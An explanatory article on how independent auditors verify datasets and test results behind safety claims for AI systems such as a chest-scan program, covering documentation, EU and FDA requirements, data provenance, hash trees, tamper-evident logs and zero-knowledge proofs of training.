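# Auditable datasets and evaluations for safety-critical AI: what auditors need to verify

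## What it means to audit a dataset or an evaluation

In an audit, someone independent of the work checks stated claims against evidence and agreed criteria. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) matter most for safety-critical systems, such as programs that read medical scans or steer cars, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Developers support the claim that such a system is safe mainly with data and test results, and they usually produce both themselves. To interpret a claim that a program finds 95% of collapsed lungs, for example, an outsider needs to know whose scans were used, who decided which of them showed a collapse, and whether any had already been used to develop the program. A dataset or an evaluation is auditable if an independent party can answer such questions with the records and access available, and so confirm or refute the safety claims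 that depend on the answers.

### From training data to a test result

Developers build a modern AI model that recognises a collapsed lung by fitting it to examples, not by writing down rules. The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them. Developers collect examples with the correct answers, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs match the answers as closely as possible. They usually end up with several candidate versions and compare them on a second collection, the validation data (also called tuning data), to pick one. They then measure the finished model on a third collection, the test data.

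A model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising them. Its validation score is also inflated, because the developers chose the version that happened to do best on those data. The test data are kept separate because only cases that influenced neither the weights nor that choice give a fair estimate of how the model will do on new ones. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, summarise Article 10 of the EU AI Act as requiring that the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

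Reading a model's code does not replace auditing its data and evaluations. The code describes arithmetic, and the same code with different weights could sort photographs of cats. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, and no one can tell from reading a million of them which scans the model will get wrong. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists this "black box" opacity among the main technical obstacles to auditing AI. Code review can still expose a test script that silently skips failed cases. Formal verification can establish that a stated condition holds for every input within a defined region, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes. But someone has to write the condition down first, and "this scan shows a collapsed lung" has no exact definition in terms of pixels. Auditors therefore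 have to check most of what matters with tests, which depend on data.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a company sells a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest scans so that doctors can look at those patients first. The company tested it on 1,200 scans from four hospitals. Of these, 300 were positive, meaning they showed a collapsed lung, and the program flagged 285 of them. The company therefore claims a sensitivity of 95%, where sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector finds.

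The 95% is based only on the 300 scans that show a collapse, a detail that a sales brochure would tend to hide. The program missed 15 of these and would have left those patients in the queue. The other 900 scans show how often the program raises a false alarm.

### Audits and the evidence they use

ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria (reproduced in *Audit*, a glossary page of ERA, the EU's railway agency). The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with, such as a law, a technical standard or, at the simplest, the developer's own claim. The definition allows internal auditors, provided they bear no responsibility for the activity they examine. When a product team examines its own product,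 Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the term "evaluation" or "assurance".

Testing and auditing are therefore different jobs, even when the same people can do both. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a test yields observations of how a system behaved under particular conditions, whereas an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the claim and state the limits of that judgement. The company in the example has done a test, and an auditor would work backwards from its result.

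Audit evidence consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable, according to the ISO definition in ERA's *Audit evidence*. Financial auditors have worked out these requirements in the most detail. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors in the United States, distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. More of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. If one careless reader labelled the 1,200 scans, another 5,000 labels from the same reader would not help the auditor.

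The standard also ranks evidence by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they get through others. Asking staff is never enough on its own to settle whether a control works. When auditors use information the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. They may also repeat a procedure themselves, which PCAOB calls reperformance. In the chest scan example, an engineer's assurance that "we tested on 1,200 scans" would be weak evidence. A spreadsheet of results would be somewhat better, and it would be better still if the auditor drew scans from the hospitals' own archives and ran the program on them. The level of assurance auditors can offer depends on how far they go in gathering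 these stronger kinds of evidence.

Whether anyone can audit a claim depends first on how its author phrased it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, writes about programs that act on a user's behalf, such as by sending email, but the definition carries over to datasets and tests. A claim is auditable when its author has specified four things:

- the policy that applies, including its version;
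- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable and have named writers;
- the rule for deciding.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails an initial check, before the auditor opens any files. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that passes this check: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A claim is undecidable when a necessary record is missing, even if many other records exist, and the auditor must then say what is missing.

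The claim of "95% sensitivity" has the same problem. An auditor could instead check a claim such as "Release 2.1 of the program, at the alarm threshold the company ships it with, flagged 285 of the 300 scans that two radiologists had marked as positive, among all the chest scans that four named hospitals took in a named month." The auditor would decide whether this is true by recounting, using the list of scans from the hospitals, the marks from the radiologists and the program's output for each scan from the company. This claim is much narrower than the original because it describes only what happened to those 300 scans. A hospital that buys the program wants to know what will happen to its own patients, and predicting that requires further claims, which also need checking.

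### What auditability is not

A dataset or system can be open, repeatable, accurate or understandable without being auditable, though people often use "auditable" to mean one of these things.

Transparency is the availability of information, and a transparent dataset can still have an unknown origin. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses 1,000 medical records from a public repository, with entries such as haemoglobin, iron stores and gene mutations. Anyone can obtain the data, but the researchers report that the repository's documentation does not let them establish whether the records come from real patients, are partly derived from real records or are wholly synthetic. They sensibly treat the records as material for comparing methods, because records of unknown origin would be worthless as evidence about patients.

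A confidential dataset can still be auditable. Hospital scans are confidential, and a company may have good reasons to keep its test set secret, but an auditor under a duty of confidentiality can open every file and compare it with the hospital's archive. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that independent auditors in many industries already review non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Privacy restricts how auditors may collect and keep evidence, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats it as a constraint on the design of an audit rather than as part of auditability. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly values disclosure mainly for its contribution to accountability, and asks that audits at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations.

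Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets the same result. A second team could rerun the analysis of those 1,000 records and get identical results without learning where the patients came from or whether they existed. Conversely, no one can repeat a particular drive through city traffic, but an auditor with sealed recordings from several independent cameras can check what the car did.

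Data quality, in the usual definition that Jung and colleagues adopt, is the fitness of data for use. A dataset can have high quality without being auditable. If excellent radiologists labelled the 1,200 scans carefully but threw away their notes, the labels might be nearly perfect, but nobody else could verify that. An auditable dataset can also be bad, and this case matters more in practice because the records allow the auditor to prove it. The international standard on data quality for machine learning lists auditability separately from accuracy, completeness, traceability and representativeness, as the table of contents of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows. The standard includes a measure called "audited records". Jung and colleagues observe that software can compute it only if someone has stored the audit information with the data; otherwise the information has to come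 from elsewhere.

Explainability concerns whether people can understand why a system gave a particular output. The chest-scan program might outline the dark strip that triggered each alarm, and a doctor might find every outline convincing but learn nothing about the collapsed lungs that the program missed. An auditor with complete records could confirm the count of 285 without knowing how the model works. Verma and colleagues also distinguish explainability from auditability, though they add that explanations help with an audit.

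### The chain behind a safety claim

At least seven things have to be true for a test score to support the conclusion that a system is safe enough in use. The table lists them for the chest-scan program, with one way each could fail without changing the 95% on the company's slide.

| What has to be true | In the example | A failure that the figure would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The records are true | The company counted every scan it tested | Staff removed 20 missed collapses as "unreadable" before counting |
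| The data are what the developer says they are | The scans come from patients of four hospitals | One hospital's share came from a public image collection |
| The data cover the conditions of use | The scanners and patients resemble the buyers' | Buyers use portable scanners, and the test included none |
| The labels are right | All 300 positives are collapses and the other 900 scans show none | The radiologists overlooked the same small collapses as the program |
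| The test was separate | The scans played no part in training or tuning | Earlier scans of some of the same patients were in the training data |
| The test was large enough | 300 positives can rule out an unacceptable miss rate | Only four of the 300 are children |
| The test measured the danger | A high score means that few patients come to harm | The 15 misses include most of the collapses that kill within an hour |

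Any one of these failures is enough to undermine the result. With the 20 discarded scans back in the count, the program found 285 of 320 collapses, or 89%. If the radiologists and the program had both overlooked 30 small collapses, the true figure would be 285 of 330, or 86%. Strength in one area doesn't make up for failure in another, so perfect labels can't fix a test on the wrong kind of scanner. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same logic to grading audits, where the overall grade is the lowest of three scores, not their average. Doubts also add up. An auditor who is 95% sure of each of the seven should be only about 70% sure that all of them hold, if the doubts are independent (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70).

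A broken link does not always make the claim false. In Zhao's terms, the 20 discarded scans contradict the claim, whereas patients who appear in both the training and the test data leave it undecidable. The program may still find 95% of collapses, but this test no longer shows that it does. An auditor can calculate limits for some flaws. If the only doubt concerned six scans with negative labels, the worst case would be 285 of 306, or 93%, and a hospital might well accept that. The damaging flaws are those whose size nobody can work out afterwards, usually because the record that would have shown it no longer exists.

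*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, 70 of which used public benchmark datasets. Sixty of those 70 used the same collection of 400 cases, or a copy of it. All 70 tested whether a model could recognise disease that was already present, and none tested prediction of future disease. A high score in any of them would therefore be no evidence that a product can give early warning. Better labels or more cases would not fix this, because the studies tested a different task from the one the product is meant to perform.

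Diabetes research has a gap in coverage. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports, citing earlier work, that 71% of the prediction studies published between 2018 and 2023 trained their models on the same 768 records, from Pima women in Arizona in the late 1980s. When researchers tested models trained on such narrow groups on real-world populations, scores fell by 0.06 to 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

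Auditors can introduce errors too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own checks of five safety benchmarks on two language models. They found that implementation details that didn't show in the reported numbers could by themselves produce a conclusion. Once they applied six due diligence requirements, none of their results qualified as confirmatory. The case study is small, but it shows why an auditor's test needs the same records as a developer's.

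### The safety case

Regulators of aviation, railways and some medical devices ask developers for a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The US Food and Drug Administration did so for infusion pumps in its 2010 guidance. The argument starts from a top-level claim, for example that the chest-scan program is acceptably safe for sorting the queue in the emergency departments of general hospitals. The developer divides this into smaller claims (the program rarely misses a dangerous collapse, doctors still read the scans it does not flag, someone notices when it stops working) until each one rests on a piece of evidence, such as the test on 1,200 scans. Zhao distinguishes the developer's argument in a safety case from an auditable claim, which is a statement that a third party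 checks against records. The two fit together because an auditor can check the claims at the bottom of the argument one at a time. Confirming the 95% figure, however, would not show whether doctors, once used to the program, leave the unflagged scans until the next morning.

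## The records an auditor starts from

An auditor who wants to check the test on 1,200 chest scans starts with a file that describes them. Without it, the auditor can't tell whether any scans are missing. Developers call this file dataset documentation, a datasheet or a dataset card. It contains only the developer's claims, but a good one is specific enough for someone else to check each entry.

### What the record has to contain

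The table gives the nine entries that an auditor needs, filled in for the invented chest-scan test.

| Entry | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how often release 2.1 misses a collapsed lung in emergency patients | Whether the company cites the result for other patients or another release |
| Sources | The image archives of four named hospitals | Whether the archives hold the listed scans |
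| Dates and sites | March 2025; 310, 290, 350 and 250 scans | Whether the hospitals' own counts for that month agree |
| Selection and exclusion | All chest scans, except 41 that staff judged unreadable (list attached) | Whether the 41 are unreadable, and how many show a collapse |
| Labelling | Two radiologists read each scan separately; a third settled 52 disagreements | Whether the separate readings exist and lead to the final labels |
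| Processing | A named script, version 3.2, shrank every scan to a fixed size | Whether the script turns the originals into the same files |
| Splits | Lists of patient numbers for training, validation and test data | Whether any patient is on two lists |
| Known gaps | No portable scanners; only four positive scans from children | Whether the scans have other gaps that the company left out |
| Permitted uses | The hospitals allow testing but not training | Whether any of these scans are on the training list |

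The exclusion entry needs to list the excluded scans, because an auditor who knows only that 41 are missing can't tell whether staff removed the hard cases.

Training and test data need different processing rules. Developers may clean training data to get a better model. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for medical device manufacturers, recommends processing test data only in ways that the finished product will also perform. If staff straighten crooked scans by hand before the test, the hospital that buys the program will get worse results than the company measured.

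Blank entries are also a problem because they don't show why the information is missing. An empty field for patients' ages could mean that nobody recorded them, that the company left them out, or that someone forgot to enter them. The FDA asks manufacturers who lack such information to explain why and to justify using the data without it. An auditor can then check the explanation, for example by asking a hospital whether it withholds patients' ages.

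### From datasheets to machine-readable files

Most of these entries go back to a few proposals from around 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a questionnaire on a dataset's purpose, creation and limits. The *Data Nutrition Label* offered an at-a-glance summary of a dataset. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets, later gave its users a dataset card template with five sections.

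In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined how often people filled in that template. In March 2023 the platform held 24,065 dataset repositories. Of these, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, which left 7,433 repositories (30.9%) with anything written on the card. Those repositories accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. The number of datasets was doubling every 18 weeks at the time, so the shares may be quite different now.

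All these templates produce prose that a person has to read. More recent formats put the same information into labelled fields that a program can process. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces this change through Open Datasheets, which exports a datasheet as structured data, to Croissant-RAI. Croissant-RAI is the "responsible AI" extension of Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024 for describing a dataset's files, columns and splits. The extension adds fields for the data's life cycle, labelling, safety, fairness and legal compliance.

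A program could use a file like this for the chest scans to confirm in seconds that the four hospitals' counts add up to 1,200, that every scan dates from March 2025, that the exclusion list has 41 rows, and that no patient number appears in both the training and the test list. A person could make the same checks from a prose description, but they would be slow and have to be repeated for each new version, so nobody would do them by hand for a dataset of ten million images.

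Programs can also measure the data directly. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published 18 data quality metrics in 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

None of this shows that the entries are true. A program will accept "four hospitals" whether or not the scans came from four hospitals. Many Croissant-RAI fields also hold free text, and a simple validator can check only that these fields aren't empty.

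### What EU law requires in the file

Many developers in Europe will be legally required to keep this record. The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Article 10 covers the data. Article 11 covers the file, which the Act calls technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the file's minimum contents.

Article 10 requires developers to manage their data with suitable practices. The list of these practices, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, includes design choices, data collection, the origin of the data, preparation steps (such as labelling and cleaning), the assumptions behind the data, possible biases, and gaps.

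The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarizes the quality requirement as datasets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The Act itself requires only "sufficiently" representative data and tolerates unavoidable errors, as Jung and colleagues' summary showed. An auditor who applied the Commission's summary would fail nearly every large dataset, because nearly all contain errors. The Act's wording is fairer, but it gives no number for "sufficiently".

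Under Article 11, the file must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies (organisations designated under EU law to assess products before they are sold) the information they need to assess compliance. VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, summarises Annex IV's data requirements as covering each dataset's origin, scope and characteristics, the labelling and cleaning procedures, and versioning. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for part of this, so the 2018 questionnaire influenced the law's wording. The annex also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

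The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of these rules. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may now fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. A new Article 4a lets developers use specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems if no other data would do. They must not share the data with other parties, must delete them once the bias is corrected, and must record why they needed them. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore find only the record made at the time, and not the data behind the bias check.

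The same regulation delayed the high-risk duties. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their developers change the design significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling its chest-scan program to private hospitals in July 2028 and never redesigns it might never have to comply with Article 10, though medical device law would still apply.

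Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, and the Act mostly does not apply to them directly. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into each sector's laws.

### The missing standards

The EU gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Standards are supposed to turn words like "sufficiently" into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check. A system that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts in its October 2026 update. The one standard they had published by then, on quality management, covers how a company organises its work.

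The standard for datasets, prEN 18284, was still in development in October 2026 ("prEN" marks a draft). According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data. Article 10 leaves these terms undefined. Until the standard is published, European developers have a 2024 technical report on data governance, which Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists as published. Like other technical reports, it gives information but sets no requirements.

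Some of the law may be impossible to standardise. In his 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport explained that his committee had left out the conditions for using protected data partly because nobody knew how to write a standard for phrases like "strictly necessary".

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows a draft that does well in the enquiry to skip the vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The first edition of a standard could therefore be published with known objections unresolved, so an auditor should note which edition a developer followed.

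The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, whose first four parts were published in 2024, is an international alternative. Part 1 explains the terms and Part 2 contains the quality measures. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, defines no metrics of its own. Part 4 describes a process for achieving quality, including how to organise labelling, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*.

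All four parts were at the enquiry stage for adoption as European standards in November 2024. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), a short report from 26 November that relies on Chinese state television, reports that European bodies have adopted Part 4 as a reference for more than 30 countries, but does not name the bodies. A European standard creates the legal presumption of compliance only if it is listed in the Official Journal.

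### The FDA's draft and its example

The FDA's draft guidance is more specific about data than the AI Act. For both training and test data, it asks manufacturers for:

- the names of the hospitals or other sites, the collection period and the size of each dataset;
- the method that fixed the correct answers, and how uncertain those answers are;
- the qualifications and instructions of the people who labelled the data, and how they settled disagreements;
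- the controls that kept the test data away from the developers;
- the make-up of the data by disease severity, age, sex, race and equipment, with results for each subgroup.

It also suggests test data from at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States. These recommendations are not binding, and the document has been a draft since January 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, below the A-list in priority. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in 2026 that staff were still working through the comments and planned to issue a final version.

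The draft includes an example of a public summary with a completed model card. The FDA doesn't require model cards and says the example is not a template. It describes an invented program that screens electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for "Disease X", and a test of that program on 25,000 patients at five sites. Because the numbers are fictitious, auditors can practise on the example without affecting anyone's treatment.

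A program would catch some of the slips if the figures were in labelled fields. The five sites' shares of the patients add up to 101%. The results table gives the total number of patients as 2,500. The study summary lists the reasons for excluding patients, and the model card gives the same reasons plus one more, corrupt or missing signals. A hospital needs to know which list is right, because real electrocardiograms are often recorded with loose wires.

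Two other problems take more thought to spot. One table lists the new program's sensitivity as 87%, compared with 82% for an older device. The 87% comes from data that the developer held back during tuning. On the test data the program scored 84%, which cuts its lead from five percentage points to two. The second problem is that the training data came from "Hospital A and Hospital B", and the test sites are called A, B, C, D and E. If these are the same A and B, two of the five test sites also supplied training data, although the FDA recommends testing at sites not used for training. An auditor can't tell from the summary whether they are the same. This is presumably why the FDA asks manufacturers to give each site a unique name and use it consistently.

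An auditor could find all of this without seeing any electrocardiograms, because the example gives numbers and labels rather than assurances.

### Why "the data are representative" can't be audited

The same example gives only an assurance when it describes the demographic breakdown of both the training and the test data as "representative of the disease population". It includes no figures for that population, so an auditor has nothing to compare the breakdown with. The two datasets have identical shares for each race, but 25% of the training patients were 70 or older, compared with 41% of the test patients. They cannot both match the ages of people with Disease X. An auditor cannot tell which dataset is unrepresentative, and the developer could defend either.

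By contrast, anyone with a calculator can check whether the program met its targets for the test. The developer had to show that the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the lowest true value that fits the data) was at least 75% for sensitivity, the share of cases found, and at least 50% for positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. The program found 4,200 of 5,000 cases, and 4,200 of its 7,600 alarms were correct. Its sensitivity was therefore 84%, with a lower limit of about 83%, and its positive predictive value was 55%, with a lower limit of about 54%, so it met both targets.

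An auditor can still object to the targets. In the test data, 20% of patients had Disease X. In a clinic where 5% have it, a program with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would be right in only about 21% of its alarms. The auditor can raise this specific objection, which the developer has to answer, only because the record includes the 20% figure.

A claim about representativeness can take the same form, with a criterion, a threshold and a result. For the chest scans, the company might write: "The share of patients aged 70 or over in the test data should be within five percentage points of their share among all emergency chest scans at the buyers' hospitals in 2025. The shares were 35% and 38%." The auditor can check both shares by counting. The auditor can also dispute the threshold or the criterion, neither of which the original sentence gave, by arguing that five points is too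 generous or that age matters less than the type of scanner.

Mbodji and colleagues propose replacing dataset cards, which they consider unauditable, with certificates for datasets of computer code. A checker draws items at random, applies a fixed test to each, such as whether the program builds, and counts the failures. The certificate gives the count, a confidence interval for the true failure rate and the maximum failure rate that users will tolerate. The dataset is "clean" if the whole interval is at or below that maximum, "dirty" if the whole interval is at or above it, and otherwise "pending".

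The paper's own sample certificate wrongly declares a dataset clean. It reports 7 failures in 2,500 items and an upper limit of 0.48%, just under the tolerance of 0.5%. For those counts, the usual exact method gives an upper limit of about 0.58%, and the stricter formula that the paper prescribes gives about 0.83%, so the verdict should have been "pending". A reader can find this mistake in a few minutes because the certificate gives the count, the tolerance and the method, and could not have found it if the certificate had only described the dataset as "high quality".

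### The box-ticking objection

Many people who have filled in compliance forms suspect that this documentation creates paperwork without making systems safer. Developers learn what reviewers like to read, copy last year's text and tick the boxes.

The Hugging Face study gives them some support. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had all five sections of the template filled in. Yang and colleagues counted a section as complete if its heading had anything under it, even a single vague sentence. But the section on social impact, biases and limitations, which an auditor would probably turn to first, made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70%.

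Asking for counts helps more than adding headings, which people would probably fill with vague sentences too. Counts are harder to write carelessly and can expose a gap that the developer didn't mention. The FDA's example card lists one gap in its data, that only 10% of patients were under 40, but that is still 2,500 people. The table of races shows a much smaller group, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, at 0.3% of the test data. This is about 75 people, of whom perhaps 15 had the disease, too few to say much about how well the program works for them. The "known gaps" entry would pass as complete even though it omits this group. For the same reason, the EU's simplified form for smaller companies need not be a loss if the Commission shortens the written answers but still requires the numbers.

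Numerical thresholds allow a different kind of box-ticking, in which developers look at their results first and then set thresholds they already meet. An auditor can guard against this only if the record shows when the developer set each threshold and that date is hard to fake.

The objection is also right that a dishonest developer could type in 1,200 plausible rows for scans that never existed. The totals would add up, the dates would all fall in March and no patient would be on two lists, so someone would have to ask the hospitals to discover the fraud.

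## Tracing data to their source and showing that they have not changed

Even if all four hospitals confirm that they sent the company their chest scans from March 2025, the auditor still doesn't know whether the files the company used in its test are those scans. After the scans left the hospitals' archives, staff copied and shrank them, attached labels and sorted them into lists. A mistake or a deliberate change at any of these steps could alter the test result. The auditor needs a record of the steps and a way to detect changes to the files or the record.

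### Following a file back to its origin

Provenance, or lineage, is the record of where data came from and of every operation on them. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for such records. It describes entities, such as files; activities, which use some entities and generate others; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. For scan 417 in the chest-scan test, one entry would state that on 3 April 2025 a named engineer (the agent) ran the processing script (the activity), which used the original file from the second hospital to generate the smaller file in the test set (both entities). Another entry would link the scan's label to the two radiologists' separate readings. An auditor starts from the file in the test set and follows the links backwards to check whether they reach the hospital's archive.

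EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, says in its concept paper on machine learning that developers should be able to trace each dataset unambiguously to its source data, including the intermediate versions, and show that every operation on the way is reproducible. The paper is early guidance and not yet binding. EASA stresses these requests for data cleaning and transformation, when developers may fill in missing values, correct errors or remove outliers.

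To let an auditor repeat the processing of scan 417, the company has to keep the original file, the script, the versions of any software the script depends on, and the starting values of any random choices. Nobody can rerun a radiologist's judgement, so the company has to keep the original readings instead.

When data come from outside the company, EASA lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin and explain how the data were managed before it. For example, a developer who downloaded public images could treat the download as the origin, and the auditor would have to judge whether the explanation of how the images were managed before then is good enough.

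Developers usually keep scripts in a version control system such as Git, which stores every saved version with its author and date. An auditor should ask for the commit hash, a long identifier that Git computes from the files and their history. A name such as "version 3.2" is less reliable because staff can edit a script without changing its name. Datasets are often too large for Git, so developers store the files elsewhere and put only a short fingerprint of each file under version control.

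### How one changed label shows up

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a scan's hash today equals the one the company recorded in April, the file hasn't changed since.

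A hash tree, or Merkle tree, does the same for a whole dataset. A program hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one number, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. This matters because a few labels can change a score substantially. In the chest-scan test, relabelling 10 of the 15 missed collapses as "no collapse" would raise the sensitivity from 95% to 98%.

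The table shows a tree for four scans, using a toy hash simple enough to check on a calculator. The hash multiplies the first number by 37 and the second by 11, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. For a single scan, the two numbers are the scan's number and its label (1 for a collapsed lung, 0 for none). In this example, someone hides a miss by changing the label of scan 1 from 1 to 0.

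| What the hash covers | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scan 1 (label 1, then 0) | 48 | 37 |
| Scan 2 (label 0) | 74 | 74 |
| Scan 3 (label 0) | 11 | 11 |
| Scan 4 (label 1) | 59 | 59 |
| Scans 1 and 2 | 90 | 83 |
| Scans 3 and 4 | 56 | 56 |
| All four scans (the root) | 46 | 87 |

Scan 1 starts at 37 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 48. The original root is 37 × 90 + 11 × 56 = 3,946, which ends in 46. An auditor who wrote down 46 before the test and now gets 87 knows that something has changed, and can locate the change by comparing the hashes level by level. The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a cheat could easily find further changes that bring the root back to 46. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which makes such a search infeasible.

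The tree also lets an auditor check one scan without seeing the others, which helps when a hospital will release only a few files. The auditor needs only scan 1 and the hashes 74 and 56 to confirm that scan 1 belongs to the set with root 46. Checking one scan takes at most 11 hashes from the tree in a set of 1,200 scans, and at most 24 in a set of ten million. In a real dataset, the hash of each record would cover the image as well as the label.

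### Logs and signatures

The record of the steps needs the same protection as the files. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a simple log in which every entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the check detected every case. Adding an entry took about 22 microseconds and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds, so computing time is not a reason to go without such a log.

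The log gives much less protection if the company holds the only copy. Staff could change an entry and recompute all the later hashes, as Nakrani points out. In a plain chain they could also cut off the newest entries, since the shorter chain would still be consistent. To prevent both, the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside, such as a timestamping service or the auditor. An outside timestamp is also hard to fake, so the auditor can use it to check, for example, that the company set its pass mark before it saw the results.

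A digital signature shows who vouched for a hash. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If each hospital signs the root hash of the scans it exports, the company can't add invented scans later without detection, because it can't produce the hospital's signature for the new root. Checking the signatures would expose a developer who typed in 1,200 plausible rows, provided that the hospitals keep their keys secret and sign only scans from their archives.

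### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a label hasn't changed, but the label may have been wrong from the start. If both radiologists overlooked a small collapse, the hash will still match their incorrect label. Similarly, an unaltered log entry may have been false when a person or program wrote it.

The root also covers only the scans that were in the set when someone computed it. If staff had already discarded 20 scans of missed collapses, every hash would still match, and auditors could discover the omission only from a record of exclusions or the hospital's own list.

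The auditor should therefore find out when the company published the root. A company that publishes it after the test can first relabel the cases its system missed. A company that publishes before the test can still mislead the auditor by publishing ten roots, for ten versions of the dataset, and showing only the version with the best score. An auditor with access to the whole log can see the other nine roots and ask about them.

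Even an intact file may not be the one the developers used. A company could hash a clean training set and then train its model on something else.

### Proving which data trained a model

Auditors could check which data a model was trained on by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but the company would have to hand over its data. A mismatch would also prove little, because training on different hardware often gives slightly different weights even with identical data.

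A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The company first publishes a commitment to its dataset and model, which fixes their contents, as a hash does, but keeps them hidden. It then expresses the training as a large set of equations and proves that the committed data and weights satisfy them. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this method to models built from decision trees. Its guarantee is that a company can produce a valid proof only if it knows a dataset from which the stated training procedure yields the committed model.

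These proofs are slow to produce. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it takes a long time, often involves random choices, and carries its state from one step to the next. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds per step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 102 days to prove. *zkLLMPoT* reports certifying a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for one step.

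Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, reduce the work by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They also keep the original weights fixed and train small additions called adapters. The trainer publishes the root of a hash tree that covers each example and its source, licence and processing. For every step, the trainer proves that the examples came from this tree and that the adapters changed as the published training plan prescribes. A program then combines these proofs into one of about 4 megabytes. When the researchers deliberately departed from the plan, the proof failed.

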